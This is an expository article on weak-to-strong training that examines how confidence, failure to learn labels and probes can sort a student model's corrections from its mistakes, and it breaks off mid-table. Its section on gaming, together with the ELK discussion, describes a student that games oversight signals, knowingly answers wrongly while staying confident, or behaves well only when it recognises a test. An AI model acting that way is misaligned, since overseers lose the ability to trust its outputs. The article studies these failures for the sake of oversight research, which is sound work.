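# Signals for telling a student model's corrections from its mistakes without ground truth

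## Student, supervisor and the two kinds of disagreement

Weak-to-strong training means training a machine-learning model on labels from a less capable model or person. The less capable party is called the weak supervisor, the model that learns from it is the student, and the labels are called weak labels because some of them are wrong. Interest in this kind of training comes mainly from AI safety. A person who cannot follow a million lines of model-written code may still have to label it as safe or dangerous, and some of those labels will be wrong.

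A student's answer sometimes differs from the weak supervisor's label. The disagreement is a correction if the student is right and a mistake if the student is wrong. Without the true labels, telling the two apart has to rely on indirect signals: whether the student failed to learn the weak label, how confident it is, how consistent its answers are, whether several weak supervisors agree, and what a probe (a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input) detects in the student.

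The standard experiment comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared three models. For their language tasks they split each dataset in half. On one half they fine-tuned a small pretrained model with true labels, fine-tuning being further training on a particular task, and this model became the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the other half became the weak labels, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those. Finally they fine-tuned the large model on true labels, to get a ceiling on what the student could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

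PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on true labels. In one of their image experiments, the supervisor (AlexNet, an old network) classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of about 0.42.

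Results varied by task. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, while on reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer) students usually recovered about a tenth. Adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. *Trust Functions* (2026) reported that students matched those trained on true labels in world knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles after a learned filter discarded the weak labels it rated as untrustworthy. However, even a student with a PGR of 1 still makes errors, and the PGR does not identify them.

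Computing a PGR requires true labels, so it can be measured only in experiments. Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiment may overstate how well the student performs, for two reasons. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, which may lead them to copy human errors more readily than today's students copy a small model's errors. The student's pretraining text also probably contained many of the test questions in some form, which makes the right answers easier to draw out.

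### Corrections and mistakes

Replacing an old classifier with a new one produces the same two kinds of disagreement. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call a case that only the new model gets right a positive flip, and a case that only the old model gets right a negative flip. They trained the same image network twice from different random starting points. Both versions reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so swapping one for the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of images and correct as many. Replacing AlexNet with a far more accurate network still introduced errors on about 3%. A student that beats its supervisor is therefore likely to make some mistakes that its supervisor does not.

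A student is right when its answer fits the concept that the supervisor meant to teach. Some disagreements are about facts, as when supervisor and student both judge whether a passage answers a question and one of them misreads the passage. Others arise because the student has learned to answer a different question from the intended one. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models under 69 shifts between training data and test data, and found that the models did not by default learn to judge whether a reply follows instructions. They favoured personas that resemble internet text. When such a student contradicts its supervisor, it is mistaken, even if it judges that resemblance accurately. It may also be confident and consistent, so signals that measure those properties may not distinguish its mistakes from corrections.

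In some tasks the intended concept is unsettled. *VariErr NLI* (2024) studies judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. It uses annotators' explanations, and later checks of those explanations, to separate labelling errors from differences that have a valid reason. Valid differences may be more common than errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements counted as pure error. On such data, a student's disagreement with its supervisor is neither a correction nor a mistake until someone settles what the concept is.

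Once the concept is fixed, and if the task has only two possible answers, simple bookkeeping gives the share of corrections. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy and d the disagreement rate, all as fractions of the same set of cases. Let c be the fraction of cases that are corrections and m the fraction that are mistakes. When two parties give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so c + m = d. The student's accuracy is the fraction on which both are right plus c, and the supervisor's is that same fraction plus m. Subtracting one from the other gives c − m = s − a. Solving for c and dividing by d gives q, the share of corrections among disagreements:

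q = 1/2 + (s − a) / (2d)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student disagrees with it on 20%. The table gives the counts per 100 cases for a student with 80% accuracy and for one with 72% accuracy.

| Per 100 cases | Student at 80% | Student at 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 61 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 19 |
| Corrections | 15 | 11 |
| Mistakes | 5 | 9 |
| Share of corrections (q) | 75% | 55% |

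Both students beat their supervisor, but someone who sided with the second student in every disagreement would be wrong almost half the time. The size of the gain does not determine q either. A ten-point gain with 10% disagreement means every disagreement is a correction, while the same gain with 30% disagreement means only two-thirds are. In both columns, most of the student's errors (15 out of 20, and 19 out of 28) fall where it agrees with the supervisor, so even perfect sorting of the disagreements would not remove them.

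In the formula, d can be found by counting and a may be known from an earlier test of the supervisor, but s is unknown. Without s, q could be anything from 0 to 1 when a = 0.70 and d = 0.20.

Tasks with more than two answers add a case in which both parties are wrong and still differ, as when each proposes a different losing move in a chess puzzle. If b is the fraction of such cases, c − m is still s − a, with m now counting only the cases in which the supervisor is right, but c + m is only d − b. The formula becomes

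q = 1/2 + (s − a − b) / (2d)

With b = 0.04, the first student's share of corrections drops from 75% to 65%. Cases where the student and supervisor give different wrong answers count as mistakes, but reverting to the weak label does not fix them. In open-ended work, where there are many ways to be wrong, b could be large. Burns and colleagues avoided this complication on their language benchmarks by converting them all to two-answer tasks.

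### How to score a signal

A signal gives each disagreement a number, and a threshold on that number determines which disagreements pass. How informative a pass is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the fraction of corrections that pass divided by the fraction of mistakes that pass. By Bayes' rule, passing multiplies the odds that a disagreement is a correction by this ratio.

A threshold that passes 60% of corrections and 20% of mistakes has a likelihood ratio of 3. For the student at 80%, the odds that a disagreement is a correction rise from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, so 90% of the disagreements that pass are corrections. For the student at 72%, the odds rise from 11 to 9 to 11 to 3, so about 79% are corrections. With the same signal, the share of passing disagreements that are corrections can therefore be quite different depending on q, which is usually unknown.

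Disagreements that fail have a likelihood ratio of 40/80, which halves the odds that they are corrections. For the second student, this leaves 38% corrections, so going back to the weak label in these cases raises accuracy from 72% to about 75%. For the first student, 60% of the failing disagreements are still corrections, so going back to the weak label would lower accuracy from 80% to 78%. The signal is just as informative for the first student, but it should not change any choice between the two answers. It could still pick out cases for a person to check.

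Because the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds at once. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it, for confidence, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a signal can do well on it even if its values are poor probabilities. How closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right is a separate property, called calibration. To measure how well a signal separates corrections from mistakes, the AUROC must be computed only on the cases where the student and supervisor disagree.

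A signal can have a high AUROC over all cases and still be useless on disagreements. For example, a signal that scores 1 wherever both models are right and 0 everywhere else detects only easy cases. For the student at 80%, its AUROC over all cases is about 0.91, but every disagreement scores 0, so its AUROC on disagreements is exactly 0.5.

This worry is realistic. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a score has an AUROC of 0.9 over two questions pooled together but 0.5 within each. The paper also tests four certainty scores, all computed from next-word probabilities, on five models and three mathematics and science benchmarks. For every model and score, certainty was better at identifying the questions the model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B,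 the separation within a question was close to chance. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had already proposed a measure restricted to pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong. Sorting disagreements lies somewhere between the two tasks, since it compares different questions, but only those on which the student and supervisor disagree. Some information about difficulty may still help there, though probably much less than a pooled AUROC suggests.

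### Why every signal rests on an assumption

Suppose an investigator has a set of unlabelled cases from a two-answer task and has recorded everything observable about them: the inputs, the weak labels, the student's answers and confidence, repeated samples, other supervisors' labels and every internal activation. This record would be the same if the true answer were reversed on every disagreement and unchanged everywhere else. But the reversal would turn every correction into a mistake and vice versa, so a q of 75% would become 25%, and a signal's AUROC on disagreements would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. No calculation on the record can therefore tell the investigator which set of answers is correct.

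Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result for a classifier that moves from labelled data to a new, unlabelled population. Without further assumptions, the classifier's accuracy on the new population can be identified only if the true relation between inputs and labels can also be identified. They show that the same data can yield two different error rates, depending on whether one assumes that the mix of inputs or the mix of labels has shifted.

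For weak-to-strong training, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors and trained students. The student's mean squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Without true labels, any procedure for judging whether the student improved on its supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds. The proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, which excludes the usual fine-tuning of a language model, but the swap described above does not require this linearity.

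Signals can still be useful, because the two worlds need not be equally plausible, and an assumption gives us a reason to set one of them aside. Garg and colleagues offer a confidence-based method that estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods across many datasets, though they acknowledge that it must fail under some distribution shifts.

A strong enough assumption can settle whether a student's disagreement with its supervisor is an improvement. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to its misfit, meaning the distance between its predictions and the weak labels. In the simplest case, with squared error and a linear student that can represent the truth, gain equals misfit, so the improvement can be measured without true labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization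 Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the relation to classification, with an added error term where the set of possible students is not convex. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, instead assume that classifiers are independent, and prove that one can then estimate each classifier's accuracy from predictions alone. The guarantee fails if supervisors' errors are correlated. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from a weaker assumption, using logical constraints to identify predictions that contradict each other, at least one of which must be wrong. The contradiction does not show which one, so they also assume that classifiers that agree are more likely to be correct.

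Probes face the problem in another form. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting latent knowledge* concerns models that represent facts their supervisors cannot see, such as tampering with a camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. A person watching the screen gives the same label in both, and so does a "human simulator", a model that has learned to predict the person's answer instead of the truth. The activations of the model being probed may well differ between the two worlds, which is the reason to examine them. But treating this difference as the difference between true and false requires an assumption about what the activations represent.

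| Signal | Evidence for a correction | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn a weak label | The student still disagrees after training on the label | Wrong weak labels are harder for the student to learn than right ones |
| Confidence | High certainty in the student's own answer | Certainty tracks correctness on contested cases, as well as ease in general |
| Consistency | The same answer across samples, paraphrases and training seeds | The student's errors vary more than its right answers do |
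| Agreement among supervisors | Other weak supervisors side with the student | Supervisors do better than chance and rarely share errors |
| Probe | Activations point to the student's answer as true | The student represents truth separately from what the supervisor would say, and the probe finds it |

All five also assume that the student is answering the intended question.

### Three forms of gaming

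An assumption that holds when researchers first measure a signal can fail later. Gaming is anything that raises a signal without making the student's answer more likely to be right, so it lets more mistakes pass. If the threshold above passed 50% of mistakes instead of 20%, and still passed the same share of corrections, the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2. Passing would then raise the first student's 75% only to about 78%, and the second student's 55% to about 59%.

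Training pressure arises when developers put the signal into the training objective or use it to choose between versions of the student. Training then favours whatever raises the signal, whether or not it improves accuracy. For example, the confidence term used by Burns and colleagues improved accuracy on most of their language tasks, but it also directly reinforces confident answers, so high confidence is weaker evidence of correctness after training than before. They list robustness to optimisation pressure among their open questions. A model can game the signal in this way without planning to. *ELK Proposal* points out that a human simulator reaches minimal training loss simply because it reproduces the process that made the labels.

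Shortcut features can inflate a signal even if nobody trains on it. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation receive higher certainty than ordinary words, as do the later pieces of a split word compared with the first. A response full of formulas can therefore have higher average certainty than one in prose, whether or not it is correct. Investigators can look for a shortcut they suspect by comparing disagreements that match on that feature, but this method doesn't help with shortcuts they haven't thought of.

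Intent would also require the student to represent how its overseers check its answers and to have a goal that passing those checks serves. Such a student could knowingly give a wrong answer while keeping its confidence high and its answers consistent across paraphrases. It might also behave well on any case it recognised as a test. If it did, the signals' measured ability to separate corrections from mistakes on labelled cases would not carry over to unlabelled ones.

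## What the student's failure to learn a weak label shows

Training rewards a student for reproducing its supervisor's labels. If the student still gives a different answer after training, the label may have been wrong and conflicted with what the student learned elsewhere, or it may have been right but too hard for the student to learn. Disagreement is evidence of a correction only if wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones.

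A likelihood ratio measures how much harder wrong labels are to learn than right ones. It is the rate at which the student contradicts wrong labels divided by the rate at which it contradicts right ones. The earlier student with 80% accuracy contradicts 50% of the wrong labels and 7% of the right ones, a ratio of 7. For the student with 72% accuracy, the ratio is about 2.9. Applying each ratio to the odds that a label is wrong only gives back q, the share of that student's disagreements that are corrections, so an investigator can learn nothing beyond q from the fact of disagreement alone. Ranking one disagreement above another requires a graded signal, such as the labels of similar cases or how long the student kept contradicting the label during training.

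### How often students copy errors

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the fraction of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. The student had not trained on these inputs, so a disagreement means it had not learned the supervisor's way of answering, not that it had failed to memorise a particular label. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was high on all their tasks and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement beyond that must come from copied errors.

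They then looked separately at the inputs the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. Agreement with the supervisor fell as students got larger, especially where the supervisor was wrong. This surprised them, because the larger students had more capacity to fit the errors and were trained without early stopping. They suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. When they added the term that reinforces the student's confidence, agreement in a few settings fell below the student's own accuracy. In a two-answer task, that happens only if the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors.

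Copying also grew during training. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. The student was learning the supervisor's errors as a pattern; ordinary overfitting cannot explain the fall, because it requires seeing the same examples repeatedly. On the language tasks, stopping at the moment of highest true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best fitted the weak labels. This method is not usable without true labels, which are needed to find that moment, but the result suggests that a student's disagreement with its supervisor can be more informative at one point in training than at another.

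Later work only partly confirms the effect of size. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors under modified training methods, such as the confidence term, but that agreement stayed about the same across sizes under ordinary fine-tuning. The paper treats falling agreement as a sign of better generalisation, but agreement also falls when a student makes more mistakes. In a similar case, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, and their students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

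This makes the disagreement rate easy to game. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations for why students outperform their supervisors: greater capacity, heavier regularisation (penalties that keep a model from fitting its data too closely), and stopping training early. Developers can adjust all three, so if they choose between students by how often each contradicts its supervisor, they may pick one that has learned poorly.

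### Which errors students copy

Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors to find out what makes an error easy to copy. In one experiment, they took the internal features that a mid-sized language model computes for a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them to serve as supervisor and student. The supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce it exactly, and the student barely improved on it. When they replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, enough of them flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it apparently removed the noise and kept the supervisor's own errors.

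Another experiment kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak label to each question as if it were someone's opinion, which made the label trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

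Li and Cai prove a related result for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. Only part of a supervisor's error passes into such a student, and which part depends on the student. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ in how much error the student inherits from them. In experiments on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures the similarity between each supervisor and its untrained student, and tests whether it predicts the student's gain. Li and Cai cite the paper as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on their accuracy.

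### Wrong labels among correctly labelled neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer an explanation of why some errors are hard to copy. Their running example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule mislabels a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time" but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls it "a horrible waste of time".

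The argument groups the labelled cases by their true answer and assumes that most weak labels in each group are right. A case's neighbours could be its paraphrases or the cases closest to it in the student's representation. The student is robust at a case if it gives the same answer to the case and its neighbours. The argument also requires expansion, which means that large sets of correctly labelled cases have many wrongly labelled neighbours. For example, if expansion is 0.8, any large enough set containing 90% of the correctly labelled cases has more than 72% of the wrongly labelled cases as neighbours.

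Now suppose a student robustly gives the right answer on that 90%. Because it answers neighbours alike, it must also give the right answer on more than 72% of the wrongly labelled cases, and so contradict their labels. It could fit those labels only by giving up right answers nearby or by treating similar cases differently. For a student that is robust everywhere and disagrees with the weak labels on a small enough fraction of cases, the theorem says

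student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3v/2)

where d is the disagreement rate within the group, α is the fraction of its weak labels that are wrong and v is the expansion. With v = 0, this only says that the student's error cannot exceed its disagreement plus the supervisor's error, which is always true. Greater expansion lowers the limit. A further version of the theorem covers students that treat most neighbours alike, though not all.

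Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors. The error limits below come from a tighter version of the formula. The disagreement and error rates are each the worst of five runs. The last row applies the identity for q to these figures as if they came from a single run, so it is only approximate.

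| | Truly negative reviews | Truly positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels that are wrong | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with weak labels | 12% | 29% |
| Theoretical limit on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |
| Implied share of corrections (q) | 79% | 47% |

The student contradicted its labels more than twice as often on positive reviews, but on those reviews a disagreement was slightly more likely to be a mistake than a correction. An investigator without true labels could not have seen this difference, because measuring expansion requires knowing which weak labels are wrong. The result also depends on the student, since a student that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible", and it would correct nothing.

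The same reasoning suggests scoring a single case by the share of its neighbours whose weak labels support the student's answer. Suppose a supervisor labels a program "safe" and the student answers "unsafe". Of the five nearest programs in the student's representation, four have the weak label "unsafe" and one "safe". Assume that all six programs have the same true answer, that both answers were equally likely beforehand, and that each weak label is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each label then multiplies the odds of its answer by 7/3. Four labels favour "unsafe" and two favour "safe" (one neighbour's and the program's own), so the odds that the student has made a correction are (7/3)² to 1, a probability of about 84%.

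If the four "unsafe" labels all come from one misunderstanding, such as a harmless function that the supervisor always mistakes for a dangerous one, together they provide only as much evidence as one independent label. The odds become 3 to 7, and the probability of a correction drops to 30%. The neighbour count is four out of five in both situations, so it alone cannot distinguish them. The student's own answer may not help either, since it partly reflects the same labels.

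### What the misfit theorem guarantees

The error that a student fails to copy can also be measured in total, as misfit. The theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes this total a lower limit on the student's improvement when the answer is a number and the loss is squared error. The functions that the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that an average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only a final linear layer. One of the functions must match the truth, and training must find the one that is closest to the weak labels over the whole population of cases. Then

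student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

with misfit measured as a mean squared distance. The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the weak labels, and the truth is another point in the same set. Lines drawn from the student to the weak labels and to the truth therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the student can only approximate the truth, or trains on a finite sample, the inequality gains error terms.

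When these conditions fail, misfit can indicate a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the roles so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one, and misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the data used to learn representations, because the larger network ended up with the worse representation. An investigator would therefore already have to know which model represents the task better to tell whether misfit indicates a gain or a loss.

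In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to classification. They keep the conditions that the model class is convex and that the student can represent the truth, and train with reverse KL divergence, a loss that penalises the student for giving probability to answers that are unlikely according to the supervisor. Their general bounds don't give this guarantee for the usual loss. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop the convexity condition and relate the expected gain to the expected misfit.

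These results all concern averages. Yao and colleagues show that the student's gain in the usual classification loss is an average over cases, and each case contributes according to how much more or less probability the student gives the true answer than the supervisor does. Large improvements on a few cases can therefore hide losses on many others.

A student can have a lower squared error than its supervisor and still be wrong every time their answers differ. Suppose a student cannot tell four programs apart, so it has to give all of them the same probability of being unsafe. All four are in fact safe. The supervisor gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, and the student learns the mean, 0.55. Every condition of the theorem for squared error holds. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.37, the student's is 0.3025, and the misfit is 0.0675, which is exactly the reduction in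 error. But if a probability above 0.5 counts as the answer "unsafe", the student gets all four programs wrong, including the three that its supervisor gets right.

Even a guaranteed gain in accuracy would be little help in judging whether a particular disagreement is a correction. If the student disagrees with the weak labels on 20% of cases and is guaranteed to gain two percentage points, the identity for q shows only that at least 55% of the disagreements are corrections, not which ones.

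### Loss and timing during training

*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares two methods for finding individual mislabelled examples, using Russian-language data. Dataset Cartography tracks a model over several passes through the data and flags examples that it consistently fails to learn. Confident Learning divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and flags an example in the remaining part if the model confidently predicts a class other than its label. The model making these out-of-fold predictions never trained on the example's label, so it cannot have memorised it, but it may still have learned the same error from similar examples in the other parts.

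Memorisation is a serious problem for scores computed from a finished model. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image networks for 40 epochs on datasets with known label errors. One was the noisiest human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 40% of its labels wrong. By the end of training, the networks reproduced 99–100% of these wrong labels, so checking where prediction and label differ caught at most 1% of them. Loss still separated wrong labels from right ones moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.75, but it had separated them much better after two epochs, before the networks had fitted the errors. For a weak-to-strong student, this suggests saving early checkpoints and recording the student's answers at each, since later training may remove the evidence.

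Memorisation also makes neighbour scores less useful, because fitting a wrong label moves the example's internal features away from its true class. In the fully trained networks, the nearest other class was the true one for at most 8% of the wrong labels in any dataset. Neighbours are therefore probably more useful if they come from the student's representation before fine-tuning or from an early checkpoint.

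Li and colleagues propose a score that still works after a network has memorised wrong labels. For each example, they compute which of the network's parameters training would still change, ignoring the size of the change. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" combines the content of a cat with the training signal for a dog, so its pattern of changes is typical of neither class. If relabelling it as a cat makes the pattern fit better, they flag the label. On the CIFAR-10 data, the score reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 after the networks had memorised nearly every error. The method flagged 61–72% of the wrong labels, and 97–98% of its flags were right. On a version with 100 classes, it flagged 31–45%, with 94–96% of the flags right. Confident Learning reached a similar AUROC overall but needed four further training runs and about 100 times as much computation.

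Precision is this high partly because many labels were wrong to begin with. If only 10% were wrong, the same hit and false-alarm rates would lower a precision of 97% to about 84%. The AUROCs cover all training labels, so they do not measure how well the scores separate corrections from mistakes where network and label disagree. The finished networks hardly ever disagreed with their labels, so most of the errors the new score detected were ones the networks had copied. Detecting these could be valuable in weak-to-strong training, where the student shares many of its errors with its supervisor. However, the score compares each example with the average of its labelled class, so it could fail if the supervisor mislabels most of a class in the same way.

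### Copied errors and rare correct labels

Systematic label errors can be so easy to learn that the student never disagrees with them. One example is RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents for testing classifiers. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the whole collection and found about 10.5% of its labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. But the best reported model agrees with the test labels 98.8% of the time. If the test labels are wrong at the same overall rate, the model reproduces almost nine-tenths of the wrong ones even if every disagreement is a correction, so a search for disagreements would miss most of the errors. Some of this agreement may come from memorisation, since about 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

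The supervisor and student can also share a source of error. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most theory assumes clean task data, but in practice both the supervisor and the unlabelled cases often have systematic biases, for instance from data collection. If a misleading feature goes with the same wrong answer across a whole neighbourhood, a robust student will spread the error instead of correcting it.

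A more capable student may make the problem worse, because with enough weak labels it could learn its supervisor's habits, errors included. Similarly, a reader who expects correctly spelled words passes over most typos in a textbook, because they fit no sentence the reader considers plausible, but someone who has read enough of the publisher's books could learn which typos to expect. Burns and colleagues make the same point about unlimited training data, where fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. Their larger students copied fewer errors, but those students had only limited data to learn the errors from. Pretraining on text that the supervisor wrote might also make its habits easier to learn.

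Rare but correct labels cause the opposite problem. Suppose a program resembles hundreds of safe ones but contains a single dangerous call, and the supervisor correctly labels it "unsafe". Nearly all its neighbours are labelled "safe", the student's loss on the label stays high, and the student may keep contradicting the label until late in training. Every signal in this family would then wrongly indicate that the student's mistake is probably a correction.

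Handwriting data give some idea of how common such cases are among flagged labels. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) flags transcriptions that differ strongly from a model's reading, and people then check them. The flagged transcriptions that were not errors were valid but difficult samples. Lower thresholds caught more errors but also flagged more of these samples. On one test set, the strictest thresholds gave high precision but found fewer than 30% of the errors.

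## The student's confidence

An investigator can use the student's confidence to rank its disagreements with the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels two programs "safe" and the student labels both "unsafe", one with 97% confidence and the other with 60%. The more confident answer is more likely to be a correction if the student's confidence tracks its accuracy on cases where it disagrees with the supervisor. Most published measurements pool these cases with ones where the two agree, so they support this assumption less than they seem to.

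### Ways of measuring confidence

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. When the answer is a single token, such as "0" or "1", the student's confidence is the probability of the token it chooses, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed answers add up to 1. The margin is the gap between the two most probable answers. In a two-answer task, a confidence of p gives a margin of 2p − 1, so both measures rank disagreements identically. With more answers the rankings can differ, because probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 give the same confidence as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 but a much smaller margin.

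A free-text answer has many tokens, and the product of their probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Length-normalised log-probability avoids this by averaging over the answer's T tokens:

score = (1/T) × Σ log p(token, given the question and the earlier tokens)

However, the average can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.99 to 19 tokens of a 20-token answer, but only 0.5 to the token that determines whether the program is safe. Converted back to a probability, the score is still about 0.96. Padding an answer with predictable words therefore raises the score without making the answer more likely to be right.

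Users can get a model's stated confidence without access to its probabilities by asking it for a percentage. *BaseCal* (2026) distinguishes this from P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct when asked to judge it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research in which stated confidence was better calibrated than answer probabilities in instruction-tuned models, but also work that found stated confidence too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty. Because a stated percentage is generated text, training can change it without changing the answer.

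P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a trained estimate of whether the student can answer a question correctly. Developers need questions with known answers to train it, though these can come from a different task. (Counting how often repeated samples agree gives yet another estimate of confidence, but this is a measure of consistency.)

### Good calibration overall, poor calibration on disagreements

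Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort cases into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. An ECE of 0 means that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time overall, but their accuracy may differ in cases where the supervisor disagrees.

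Consider 1,000 cases on which a student is 90% confident:

| | Cases | Student right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student agrees with the weak label | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Student disagrees with the weak label | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The ECE is 0, yet an investigator who trusted the student's 90% confidence would expect 10 mistakes among the 100 disagreements, but there are actually 46. Agreements are nine times as common as disagreements, so the student's 4-point underconfidence on agreements offsets its 36-point overconfidence on disagreements.

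We should expect the student to be overconfident when the supervisor disagrees with it. A supervisor that does better than chance provides some evidence about each case, so its disagreement should usually lower the student's confidence, unless that confidence already takes the evidence into account. This can happen even if the student is calibrated, because calibration averages over all cases with the same confidence, whatever the supervisor's label.

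A student's confidence can also separate corrections from mistakes perfectly if it is poorly calibrated. If a student is 99% confident in every correction and 97% confident in every mistake, its AUROC on disagreements is 1, although it is badly overconfident in its mistakes.

Temperature scaling is a common way to repair calibration. It divides all the model's scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax converts them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence but doesn't change any answers. In a two-answer task it also doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so it cannot improve the AUROC on disagreements, however much it reduces the ECE. It may still help an investigator decide how much to trust a given level of confidence.

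### Who is right when a confident model contradicts a label

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether confidence separates corrections from mistakes. They used four datasets labeled for whether a text is factually consistent with a source: summaries (MNBM), dialogue (BEGIN), fact verification (VitaminC) and paraphrases (PAWS). They ran four language models on 160 examples from each dataset, with four differently worded prompts. The main results come from an ensemble of the two better models, GPT-4 and PaLM2. For each example, they averaged the probabilities of "consistent" and "inconsistent" over both models and all four prompts. They took the more probable answer as the ensemble's prediction and its average probability as the confidence.

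Two experts then judged every example on which the ensemble contradicted the original label. They saw the examples in random order, without the original label or the models' answer, and worked independently before discussing their differences. They agreed on 76% of the examples before the discussion and 93% after it. Most of the changed judgments went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a problem that the other had missed.

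The published percentages imply these counts:

| Dataset | Disagreements out of 160 | Original label wrong | Share of corrections (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 | 27 | 43% |
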